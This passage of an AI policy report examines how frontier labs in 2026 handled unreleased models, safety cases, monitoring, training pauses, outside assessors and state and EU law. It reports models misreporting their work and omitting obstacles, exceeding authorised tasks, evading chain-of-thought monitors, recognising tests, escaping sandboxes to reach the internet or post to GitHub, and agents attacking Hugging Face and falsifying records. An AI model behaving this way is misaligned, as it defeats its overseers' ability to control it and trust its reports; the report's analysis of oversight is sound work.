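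Withholding the model probably did little to reduce catastrophic risk in the sense used here. Anthropic says its policy on catastrophic risks did not require withholding it, and that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have stayed low even after a general release. The main benefit was protecting the public from a possible wave of cyberattacks, which could have been very costly without causing mass death.

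### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but announced on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe.

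The model had these faults, but it also improved on earlier ones by being less likely to give up before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles.

Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. But the same faults matter inside the company, where a model that misreports its work could mislead the people building its successor. OpenAI planned to keep the model's base and train it further towards later versions of GPT-6, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

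OpenAI kept releasing other models with dangerous skills. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) explains that Terra meets the higher of the company's two thresholds for hacking ability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving that model's predecessor.

### Employees who doubt that release can be safe

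On 24 November Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. She cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some of those involved wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise in which companies would offer products for business, science and mathematics that give access to only some of a model's capabilities.

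The report is good evidence of a serious debate, but weaker evidence of how many employees share these doubts. The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small fraction of the staff. OpenAI's tests give some support to their claim that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

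A model that is hard to control is still hard to control when only the company's own staff use it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic had also delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow time to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

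The attack on Hugging Face supports Anthropic's point, since most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* claims, based on tests the company ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, keeping a model internal can make it more dangerous unless the company applies the same safeguards to internal use.

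### What a delay can achieve

Keeping a model inside the company most directly reduces misuse by outsiders. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi argues that a general release of Mythos Preview would have given attackers ways into every major operating system and browser. He contrasts it with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI initially held back because it did not know what the effects would be. GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. The danger from Mythos Preview was more specific, and Anthropic had observed the relevant skills in tests. Nobody knows how many attackers would have succeeded with it, or how much damage they would have done.

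If the company eventually releases the model, keeping it inside only postpones misuse unless something improves during the delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders need ten months with a model to find and repair the flaws it can exploit, and that attackers who have it cause 0.5 points of risk in each month before the repairs are finished. If everyone gets the model at once, the total is 5 points. If defenders get it four months early, attackers have only six months, and the total falls to 3 points. But if the company keeps the model to itself for those four months, defenders and attackers still start together, and the total is still 5 points, four months later.

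Delaying the release of a model with advanced hacking skills works much better if defenders can use the model in the meantime, as they could under Project Glasswing. OpenAI chose a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra's most advanced hacking skills, which it offered first to testers and planned to offer to more defenders later. A head start helps less if software users are slow to install fixes, or if a rival releases an equally capable model before the defenders have finished.

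A company can also use the time to fix the model. According to IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic found that nearly all of Mythos Preview's severe misbehavior came from earlier internal versions. It found the final version "greatly improved", though not free of reckless or deceptive behavior. Outsiders who used only the final version avoided the worst of these faults, but staff were exposed to them while working with the earlier versions.

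OpenAI's seven-week delay seems to have had mixed results. According to findings that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so it does not appear to have declined as much as the shelved model, GPT-6.1 Astra. But it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A direct comparison between GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra would be better evidence of what the delay achieved.

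GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, so better scores would not prove that its developers had fixed anything. Extra time before release lowers the risk only if the company can tell whether a model has been fixed or has just learned to pass the tests.

### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that these benefits may not justify delaying release, because delay widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between a company's best internal model and its best released one. The gap depends on how long the company waits and how fast its models are improving. If research becomes three times as fast, a four-month delay leaves the public behind by what used to be a year's progress.

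Nobody outside the companies can measure the gap between unreleased and public models well. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as substantially more capable than anything it had trained before. Mills's sources say that both companies' unreleased models are now far more powerful than their public ones. She also reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. This suggests a large gap in mathematics, but it could be smaller in other skills.

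A wide gap between internal and public models leaves the public and governments poorly informed. People may not prepare for abilities they have never seen, and a later release could bring several steps of progress at once. The essay also includes a guess that giving a model to a few partners misses most of the benefits of public release, because outsiders learn what a model can do by using it.

A company can reduce this problem by publishing what it knows. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview is more than 200 pages long, so the public learned a great deal about a model it could not use. But readers had to rely on Anthropic to choose the tests and describe the results. The company admits it discovered oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model. Outside users might have found other errors.

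The essay's second concern is power. While only one company has the strongest model, its leaders have an advantage over everyone else, and delaying release longer gives them more time to use it. thezvi, who supports the decision to withhold Mythos Preview, points out that Anthropic could in theory have used the flaws the model found. There is no sign that it did. Releasing the model would have removed most of this advantage, but only by giving criminals and hostile governments the same ability.

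Delaying release also keeps the model from people who could use it well. The essay says release would give outside safety researchers a better model to study and a better assistant for their work. It also mentions tools that could help people reason and coordinate. These benefits are plausible, but the essay does not estimate how much they would reduce the risk.

Finally, a company may still be using an unreleased model to help build its successor. If the successor argument is right, that work affects the total risk more than the release date does. A company that delays release for six months while continuing its research makes six more months of progress that outsiders cannot see.

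The essay therefore recommends delaying release only if the company also slows development and internal deployment. If the company delays both internal use and release by four months, its staff have the model to themselves for no longer than before. OpenAI came close to this in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during a temporary halt to training and other work on its most capable models. US export controls on Claude Fable were another partial case because, according to the essay, they may have delayed internal use as well as release but did not delay development.

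A stronger suggestion, in a footnote, is that companies should publicly release models that can do all or nearly all AI research before using them for that research. This would remove the company's head start, but also expose customers to faults that internal use might have revealed, as it did with Mythos Preview. According to the essay, internal use may help a company judge a model's alignment, but it would be better to start with lower-stakes work than AI research. Staff could find many ordinary faults that way, but perhaps not those that appear only when a model has access to valuable systems.

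### What the essay concedes

The author is tentative about all of this and says the view could easily change. The essay's largest concession is that delaying the first models with a real risk of catastrophic misuse would probably reduce that risk in the short term. Over the next one to five years, the effect is less clear, because the public would have less practice with the technology. In the long run, the essay considers delay likely to increase even the risk of misuse, because the worst weapons might come from future superintelligent systems, and how well people manage those systems could matter more than any particular defence.

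It also describes a strategy that might work better against misuse over the next few years. A company could delay each release until it would no longer advance the public frontier, so that defenders always had much stronger models than attackers. This would be expensive and would require years of discipline. If the company gave up, or a rival released a much better model, the public would face a sudden jump in capability with little preparation.

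Release also speeds up rivals, a serious downside that the essay describes as plausibly the biggest. Rivals can use the model in their own AI research and train on its answers, which shrinks the leader's advantage. Anthropic has begun trying to block the use of its models for frontier AI research, which could reduce the problem. The essay's guess is that the benefits of release are still greater, but it gives no calculation.

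Delaying release may also make it easier to delay development later. A company that has already given up revenue for safety may find it easier to slow its training, and a government that has already restricted a release may find it easier to slow training too. But a delayed release could make slowing development harder if people took it as proof that the danger was under control. The essay asks those who support delaying release as a first step to admit, at least to themselves, that their reason is to make it easier to delay development later.

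Whether to release a model depends heavily on which harms count, as the case of Mythos Preview shows. The author thought Anthropic should have released it soon after training because it did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic also rated the catastrophic risks as low, but withheld the model because of the risk of cyberattacks. Both positions are reasonable. Someone concerned only with extinction or lasting loss of control could favor release, while someone who also wanted to protect hospitals and banks from a year of damaging cyberattacks could favor a delay.

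### Four policies compared

The table compares four options a company has for a planned or newly trained model. **E** marks an entry based on evidence, **J** one based on judgement, and **D** one that is true by definition. The evidence concerns harms well short of a catastrophe, so an E means people have seen this kind of event, not that anyone has measured the catastrophic risk.

| Policy | Theft | Outside misuse | Insider misuse | Misalignment |
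|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | Possible, but the copy gives a thief less that the public lacks (J) | Begins at once (E) | Staff have only a small advantage over the public (J) | Harm possible from inside the company (E) and through customers' systems (J) |
| Delay release only | Just as possible, and the copy is worth more (J) | Lower during the delay (J), though some outsiders may still gain access (E) | Higher, because staff have the best model to themselves for longer (J) | Harm still possible from inside the company (E); the model may corrupt its successor (J) |
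| Delay release and internal deployment | Possible, but fewer people can reach the weights (J) | Same as for delaying release only (J) | Lower, except from those who control access (J) | Harm still possible in training and testing (E); less chance to corrupt research (J) |
| Do not train | No weights to steal (D) | None with this model (D) | None with this model (D) | None from this model (D) |

The evidence for outside misuse is that people have used released models for spying and extortion. Contractors used Mythos Preview without authorisation, which shows that outsiders can sometimes reach a restricted model. The break-ins of summer 2026 show that a model can do harm during testing. Most of the other entries are judgements, including the claim that a longer delay increases insider misuse.

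If the entries are right, delaying both release and internal deployment is at least as safe against each of the four dangers as delaying release alone. One objection to delaying both is that staff have less chance to discover the model's faults in ordinary work and cannot use it to improve safety research or the company's own security. Another is that the company falls behind any rival that does not delay. If the rival is less careful, the total risk could rise even though the first company's share fell.

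Not training the model removes all the danger from that model, but it has the same problem with rivals and gives up the defensive uses that Anthropic sought from Mythos Preview. The essay accepts that some models could be too dangerous to train at all, because they might escape or persuade people to deploy them. Neither form of delay would be enough for such a model, since the danger would begin before training finished.

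The choice between releasing now and delaying only the release is harder. A delay reduces a danger that people have already seen on a small scale, but may increase others that are mostly conjecture and could be far worse. Delay makes the most sense for a model that would be very useful to attackers but contributes little to AI research, and the least sense for the reverse. GPT-6.2 Astra falls between these cases. OpenAI rates it Critical for cybersecurity, and it is the first model the company has released that meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Withholding a model like that would keep its hacking skills from most attackers, but OpenAI could still use it to build the next one.

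## How should safety effort be divided between the stages?

How a company should divide its safety effort depends on both the size of the risk at each stage and how easy that risk is to reduce. In mid-2026, easy improvements were still available in the stages before release. For example, OpenAI already had AI systems that could monitor agents' reasoning, but it was not running them on the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. It has since moved much more of its safety work into training and internal use.

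### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

In its November statement, OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review assesses whether the combined safeguards are strong enough for what the model can do and what it will have access to. The company's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of its leaders, may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

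OpenAI relies on different safeguards as a model moves from research into use. During research it does not yet know how well aligned the model is, so it depends mainly on containment, which limits the harm a model can do even if it behaves badly. But staff and customers can do little with a fully contained model, so containment has to loosen once they start using it for real work, and safety then depends more on the model's own good behavior.

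| Stage | Main safeguards | What they are for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Containment and monitoring | Limiting harm from a model whose alignment is still uncertain |
| Internal deployment | Alignment, limits on access, and monitoring | Stopping a model with access to company systems from bypassing restrictions or leaking data |
| External deployment | Alignment, monitoring, refusals and filters | Preventing harm by the model and misuse by customers |

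Using several safeguards helps most if they fail independently. If alignment, containment and monitoring each failed one time in ten, independently of each other, all three would fail together one time in 1,000. But a more capable model may weaken several safeguards at once. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, showed more signs of recognising tests and was also better at evading some monitoring.

Monitoring is useful only if someone acts on it quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In November OpenAI introduced a central stop system called Control Room. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj,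 2026) reports that the system prevents further output from a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

If everyone meets these targets, OpenAI would stop a dangerous job about an hour after first detecting the problem. That would probably have limited the Hugging Face attack, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to spread from one server to several groups of servers. An hour might be too long with a more capable model, and stopping a model does not undo what it has already done on someone else's computer.

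OpenAI also seems to have reduced the difference between its internal and external safeguards. thezvi notes that the controls on staff and customer use of the GPT-6.2 models are similar, though he doubts the internal ones would be enough if the stakes were highest.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI published guidelines on what a developer should have to show before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. They cover alignment training, containment, monitoring and incident investigation.

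Alignment training is meant to stop a model from learning bad habits. The Indian Express says developers should find and repair tasks that reward cheating, and penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which they would block the run. The automatic graders should not see the model's reasoning, because that could teach the model to write reasoning that looks innocent, as METR feared with Claude Opus 4.

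Containment is for cases where alignment training fails. Developers should use checkpoints of their own models to look for weaknesses in their sandboxes and in every service a model could access. They should also keep records that nobody can alter, so investigators can trust them later.

Monitoring should have "high recall", which means that it misses few cases of misbehavior, but this leads to false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 training jobs and a model misbehaves in 10 of them. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990 jobs would produce about 109 alerts, about 100 of them false. Staff who see mostly false alarms may start ignoring alerts, so under the guidelines, a run should stop automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

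An automatic stop of this kind would not have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff did respond to an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but advised that the test could continue. The 30-minute rule is better suited to preventing that mistake, because it requires a pause unless staff can show that the alert is false.

After a serious incident, developers should run experiments to find which part of training caused the behavior, tell any affected outsiders quickly, and publish their conclusions. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that they should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model's output, such as training data it wrote or answers it graded. Such tracing is one of the few published safeguards against a misaligned model corrupting its successor. A company could use it to remove the affected data, but only after discovering that the model was misaligned.

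The guidelines also cover who decides whether a training run goes ahead. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, an employee who did not write the safety case should look for flaws in it and write a "dissent report", and the training team should have to respond. Several senior leaders, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. But all these people work for the company, and some are also responsible for research progress.

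OpenAI has started applying the guidelines. By November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to Raj. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI has separate safety reviews for internal and external deployment.

### Can a safety case cover only part of a model's life?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares safety cases for AI with those in older industries. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Engineers in such industries begin the safety case when they start designing a system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The safety case records the hazards they identified and what they did about each.

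Feakins and colleagues argue that safety cases for frontier AI have mostly tried to justify deployment after developers have finished the model, by claiming that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that nobody would accept this argument for an aircraft engine. Engineers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but an engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. For an AI model, similar decisions might include changing the training data to limit knowledge of weapons, or considering before training whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read.

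They warn that a safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document justifying a decision the company has already made. They connect this with an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that has to argue that its own run is safe has a reason to overlook signs that it isn't.

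OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism. They require an argument during training, when developers can still change the model, and someone has the job of disagreeing in the dissent report. But Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a safety case into separate parts, such as one for pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. A safety case that covers only reinforcement learning has the same weakness. For instance, it might show that a monitor works well on short training tasks, but staff might then give the model week-long projects on which the monitor works badly.

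Safety cases for AI originally covered more than the version their critics target. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the paper discusses the whole life of a system, though only briefly.

The comparison with engines is also limited because engineers can often calculate how a design change will affect an engine's strength, but AI developers cannot yet calculate how a training change will affect a model's goals. A safety case could therefore cover every stage and still be unconvincing. Even so, a record of earlier decisions would make it easier to find the cause of a failure.

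### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have rules for the period before release, and OpenAI's were not the first. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards during the development of "Critical" models. METR found that all three companies' policies set conditions for halting development, as well as release, if safeguards were inadequate.

The policies differed in who would decide. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic would refer high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promised an "affirmative case" that it had identified the most pressing risks from misaligned goals and reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind would prepare a response plan when a model reached an "alert threshold", and its internal safety councils would review the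 plan. Alert thresholds are based on what a model can do, so a model could reach one well before release.

In 2026 Anthropic particularly emphasized the step from training to internal use, with its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview and the monitor on its main internal platform. Anthropic told Mills (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*) that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly.

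OpenAI's guidelines put a formal decision earlier, during the training run. This matters for a model that could do harm in training, since a review just before staff get access would come too late. An early decision is less useful for faults that appear only when staff give a model long or unusual tasks. It is therefore better to use both approaches than to choose between them.

### The training pauses of 2026

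OpenAI has shown that a company can stop frontier training and start it again. After the Hugging Face attack, it suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and look for evidence of alignment.

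In August OpenAI also paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, which had not yet been released, until that work met stricter security standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It did so because of evidence that Astra might have critical hacking skills. The decision was unusual because the company acted partly on what a model might be able to do, as well as on what one had already done.

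The next pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model contacted an outside chatbot and that OpenAI's monitor detected it. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

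The September incident is modest evidence for using more than one safeguard. Containment failed, but monitoring caught the failure before any known serious harm. In July, OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack only after it was over. But this one success in September does not show how often the monitor would catch a model that was trying to hide.

### Outside assessors

A company may judge its own safety cases too generously. In September Anthropic pledged to give independent assessors the same access its employees have, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

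thezvi describes what each of OpenAI's four assessors will do. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. They will look at whether training rewarded such behavior, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including anything the company's own tests missed. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training.

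None of these assessments is mainly about misuse by customers. That is a sensible use of scarce access to the company, because outside researchers need that access to study a training checkpoint but can test a public model's refusals without it.

But the assessors have much less access than an employee does. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, which republishes an NPR report, says that Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee not on an approved list. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce may not publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, and all of the risk from those models is pre-release.

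None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, either. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the arrangement would make it easy for the company to hide problems. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. OpenAI is allowed to ask Apollo to remove confidential details from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing details affect its conclusions. The assessments can still find serious faults in a model, but they are a weaker check on how OpenAI responds to them.

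### One decision, two approaches

Suppose a company is partway through a reinforcement learning run. The current checkpoint passes every misuse test. It refuses to help with weapons, and filters block the requests that get past its refusals. But training records show that the model has repeatedly bypassed restrictions to get answers it was not allowed to see, and left this out of its reports. As far as anyone knows, it has not harmed anyone outside the company.

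A company focused on release would ask whether customers could do serious harm with this model, and the tests suggest they could not. The company would repair the weakness in the sandbox, record the behavior and continue training. Staff would probably start using the model as planned. Shortly before release, the company would test the finished model for unauthorized behavior and add the instructions and software needed for the customer version.

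Some evidence supports this approach. In OpenAI's own experiment, the instructions and software that customers get greatly reduced attacks on outside systems. A company can also refuse to release a model that fails its final tests, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But by then, several more weeks of training may have strengthened the habit. The model may also have learned to recognise tests, or have written code and training data for its successor.

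A company focused on the whole life of the model would first pause the run. It would preserve the records, check whether the model had reached anything outside the sandbox, and warn anyone affected. It would then look for the cause by training small versions of the model with and without the suspect tasks. If the tasks had rewarded rule-breaking, it would fix them and go back to a checkpoint from before that behavior appeared.

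If the company could not find the cause, the decision would be harder. Stronger containment might make it safe to continue for research, but giving such a model access to company systems would be risky. The dissent report would have to address this possibility, and any senior reviewer could still stop the run. If training resumed, staff would get limited access at first, for work where a mistake could do little damage. The company would also have to repeat the misuse tests, because retraining can change what a model refuses to do.

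OpenAI faced a similar decision in 2026 with its model for long-running tasks, which it withdrew from internal use and later restored. OpenAI says that during an internal evaluation, it told the model to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public post on GitHub. The model spent about an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted the results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and built on it.

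Before restoring access, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that checks a whole series of actions, because actions that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

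That was much closer to the whole-life approach, but the test was not very demanding because it replayed situations OpenAI already knew about. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi welcomed the pause but argued that developers are "sitting on a time bomb" if they correct one failure after another without dealing with the underlying tendency.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Its new monitor covered the internal use of one model, but the attack came from tests that OpenAI was not monitoring in the same way, so good safeguards at one stage did not protect the stage next to it.

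### What it costs to act earlier

Safeguards during training slow research down. OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. It estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing power needed to run it. With a fixed supply of chips, OpenAI would be able to run the monitored models about 17% less. The two pauses in training lasted about 25 days in total, although they did not stop exactly the same work.

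Whether slower research is a drawback depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. A delay gives a company more time to examine each model, which is valuable if AI is speeding up research. But it also delays safety research that uses the same computers. OpenAI tried to limit this by moving its safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. A delay at one company also gives its rivals time to catch up.

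Staff who work on training safety are not available to work on preventing misuse, which is never finished because every new model can bring back old weaknesses. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and adjusted what they refuse. thezvi says this only partly solved the problem. There is no sign that a shortage of staff caused it, but a company that moved too many people to training would take longer to find such problems. The trade-off is smaller for work that helps at several stages, such as better protection of the weights, which is useful before and after release.

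Acting earlier can also mean learning less from real use. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do, and it found the faults in its long-running model only because staff were using it. Training without internet access may have a similar drawback, since the model will first use the live internet later, when more people are relying on it.

Learning from use is a good policy only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the danger to a new plane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never on board. An unwanted post on GitHub does little harm, and developers can learn from it. They would need stronger evidence of safety before trying out a model that could attack a power grid or corrupt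 its successor.

On balance, companies in late 2026 should put a larger share of additional safety effort into training and internal use than they did before the summer. The incidents exposed specific gaps there, and some of the repairs, such as running existing monitors on more jobs, took little effort relative to the harm they could prevent. The case for this shift will weaken as companies make the easy repairs. The shift applies only to additional effort and is not a reason to reduce existing protection against misuse.

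### A common limit on training

A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of doing so, and its rivals may be less careful. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on common limits for their models. They would promise not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitoring.

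Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Before each token (a word or word fragment), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next, the log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text. A lower log-perplexity is better, and a model that assigned a probability of 1 to each correct token would score zero.

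The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports OpenAI's scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. If the scores use natural logarithms, the models typically assigned the correct token probabilities of 37% and 40%, respectively. OpenAI saw major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.7 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He also thinks AI could bring a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

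A limit based on perplexity would take effect during pretraining, before the model had tools or users, so it would also cover models a company never planned to release. It would be harder to get around than a limit on computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes a METR employee who was writing in a personal capacity and who prefers perplexity because much of the recent acceleration has come from using computing power more efficiently.

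But perplexity measures only pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years apart, yet their scores were similar because most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed all of that progress. It would also miss changes in behavior during reinforcement learning, which is when OpenAI's agents learned to look for flaws in their test environments. Pachocki accepts that perplexity leaves out advances after pretraining and proposes using other measurements alongside it.

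Companies would also struggle to compare their scores, because they train and test their models on different text. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* reports that Pachocki believes they could find a way to compare them if they agreed to be open about their results. Microsoft's AI chief has raised the same difficulty, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

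Altman supports the proposal, but it does not yet set a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that the proposal also does not define the safety milestone or specify who would check that a company had reached it. Without an outside check, a company could train a model past the limit without anyone else knowing the model existed.

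## What does the law ask of companies before release?

A common limit on training would need an outside check, most obviously from governments. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws on frontier models. Each law covers part of the period before release, but mostly through general safety plans and brief confidential summaries. Companies don't have to report on a particular model in detail until they release it. None of the laws requires a regulator to approve a model before a company trains it or gives it to staff.

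The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, was the first of the state laws. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, share much of its wording.

### What counts as deploying a model

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of its duties fall on large developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law applies to a company once it starts training a model that it intends to take past the computing threshold.

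The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This threshold is much lower than the one this report uses. The definition includes risk from developing or storing a model, so lawmakers had the period before release in mind.

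Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving the model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. This definition is close to what we have called release, and New York and Illinois define "deploy" in almost the same way.

Apollo Research's 2025 primer, by Stix and colleagues, found that "deploy" in many legal texts could be read to include internal use. The three state laws rule out that reading because they define deployment in terms of third parties, which excludes a company's own staff. The laws cover internal use through separate provisions.

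The EU AI Act is more open to interpretation. It applies when a company places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, and "putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the Act can therefore apply to internal use in the EU, drawing on work by Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote the primer.

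One difficulty is that the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models mention only placing a model on the market. But according to a recital, part of the explanatory text at the start of the Act, a model should count as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff usually need a model connected to tools and company data before they can work with it, so Kwon and Casper think most models in internal use would count. The Act exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research, but they argue that research towards a company's next commercial model should not be exempt.

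This reading is plausible, but the boundaries are untested. It also applies to use within the EU, so a company whose staff used a model only in California might have no duties under it until release.

### What California learns about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use and protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

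Every three months, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and only officials with a specific need to know may see them.

These rules leave companies a lot of discretion. Companies must summarise "any assessment", but this does not itself require them to carry one out every quarter. How often they do so depends mainly on the framework each company writes for itself. The law also does not define "internal use". The term clearly covers employees writing code with a model, but it is less clear whether it covers a model still in training or undergoing a safety test. The attack on Hugging Face came from a safety test.

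Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is so narrow that the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company whose weights had been stolen might therefore have nothing to report until someone used them to hurt people, when a warning would be far less useful.

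The Hugging Face attack is also a doubtful case under this definition. There is no sign that it hurt anyone or caused anything like $1 billion in damage. It could qualify if the agents had used deception to subvert OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some agents falsified records, but METR saw little sign that they were trying to deceive people.

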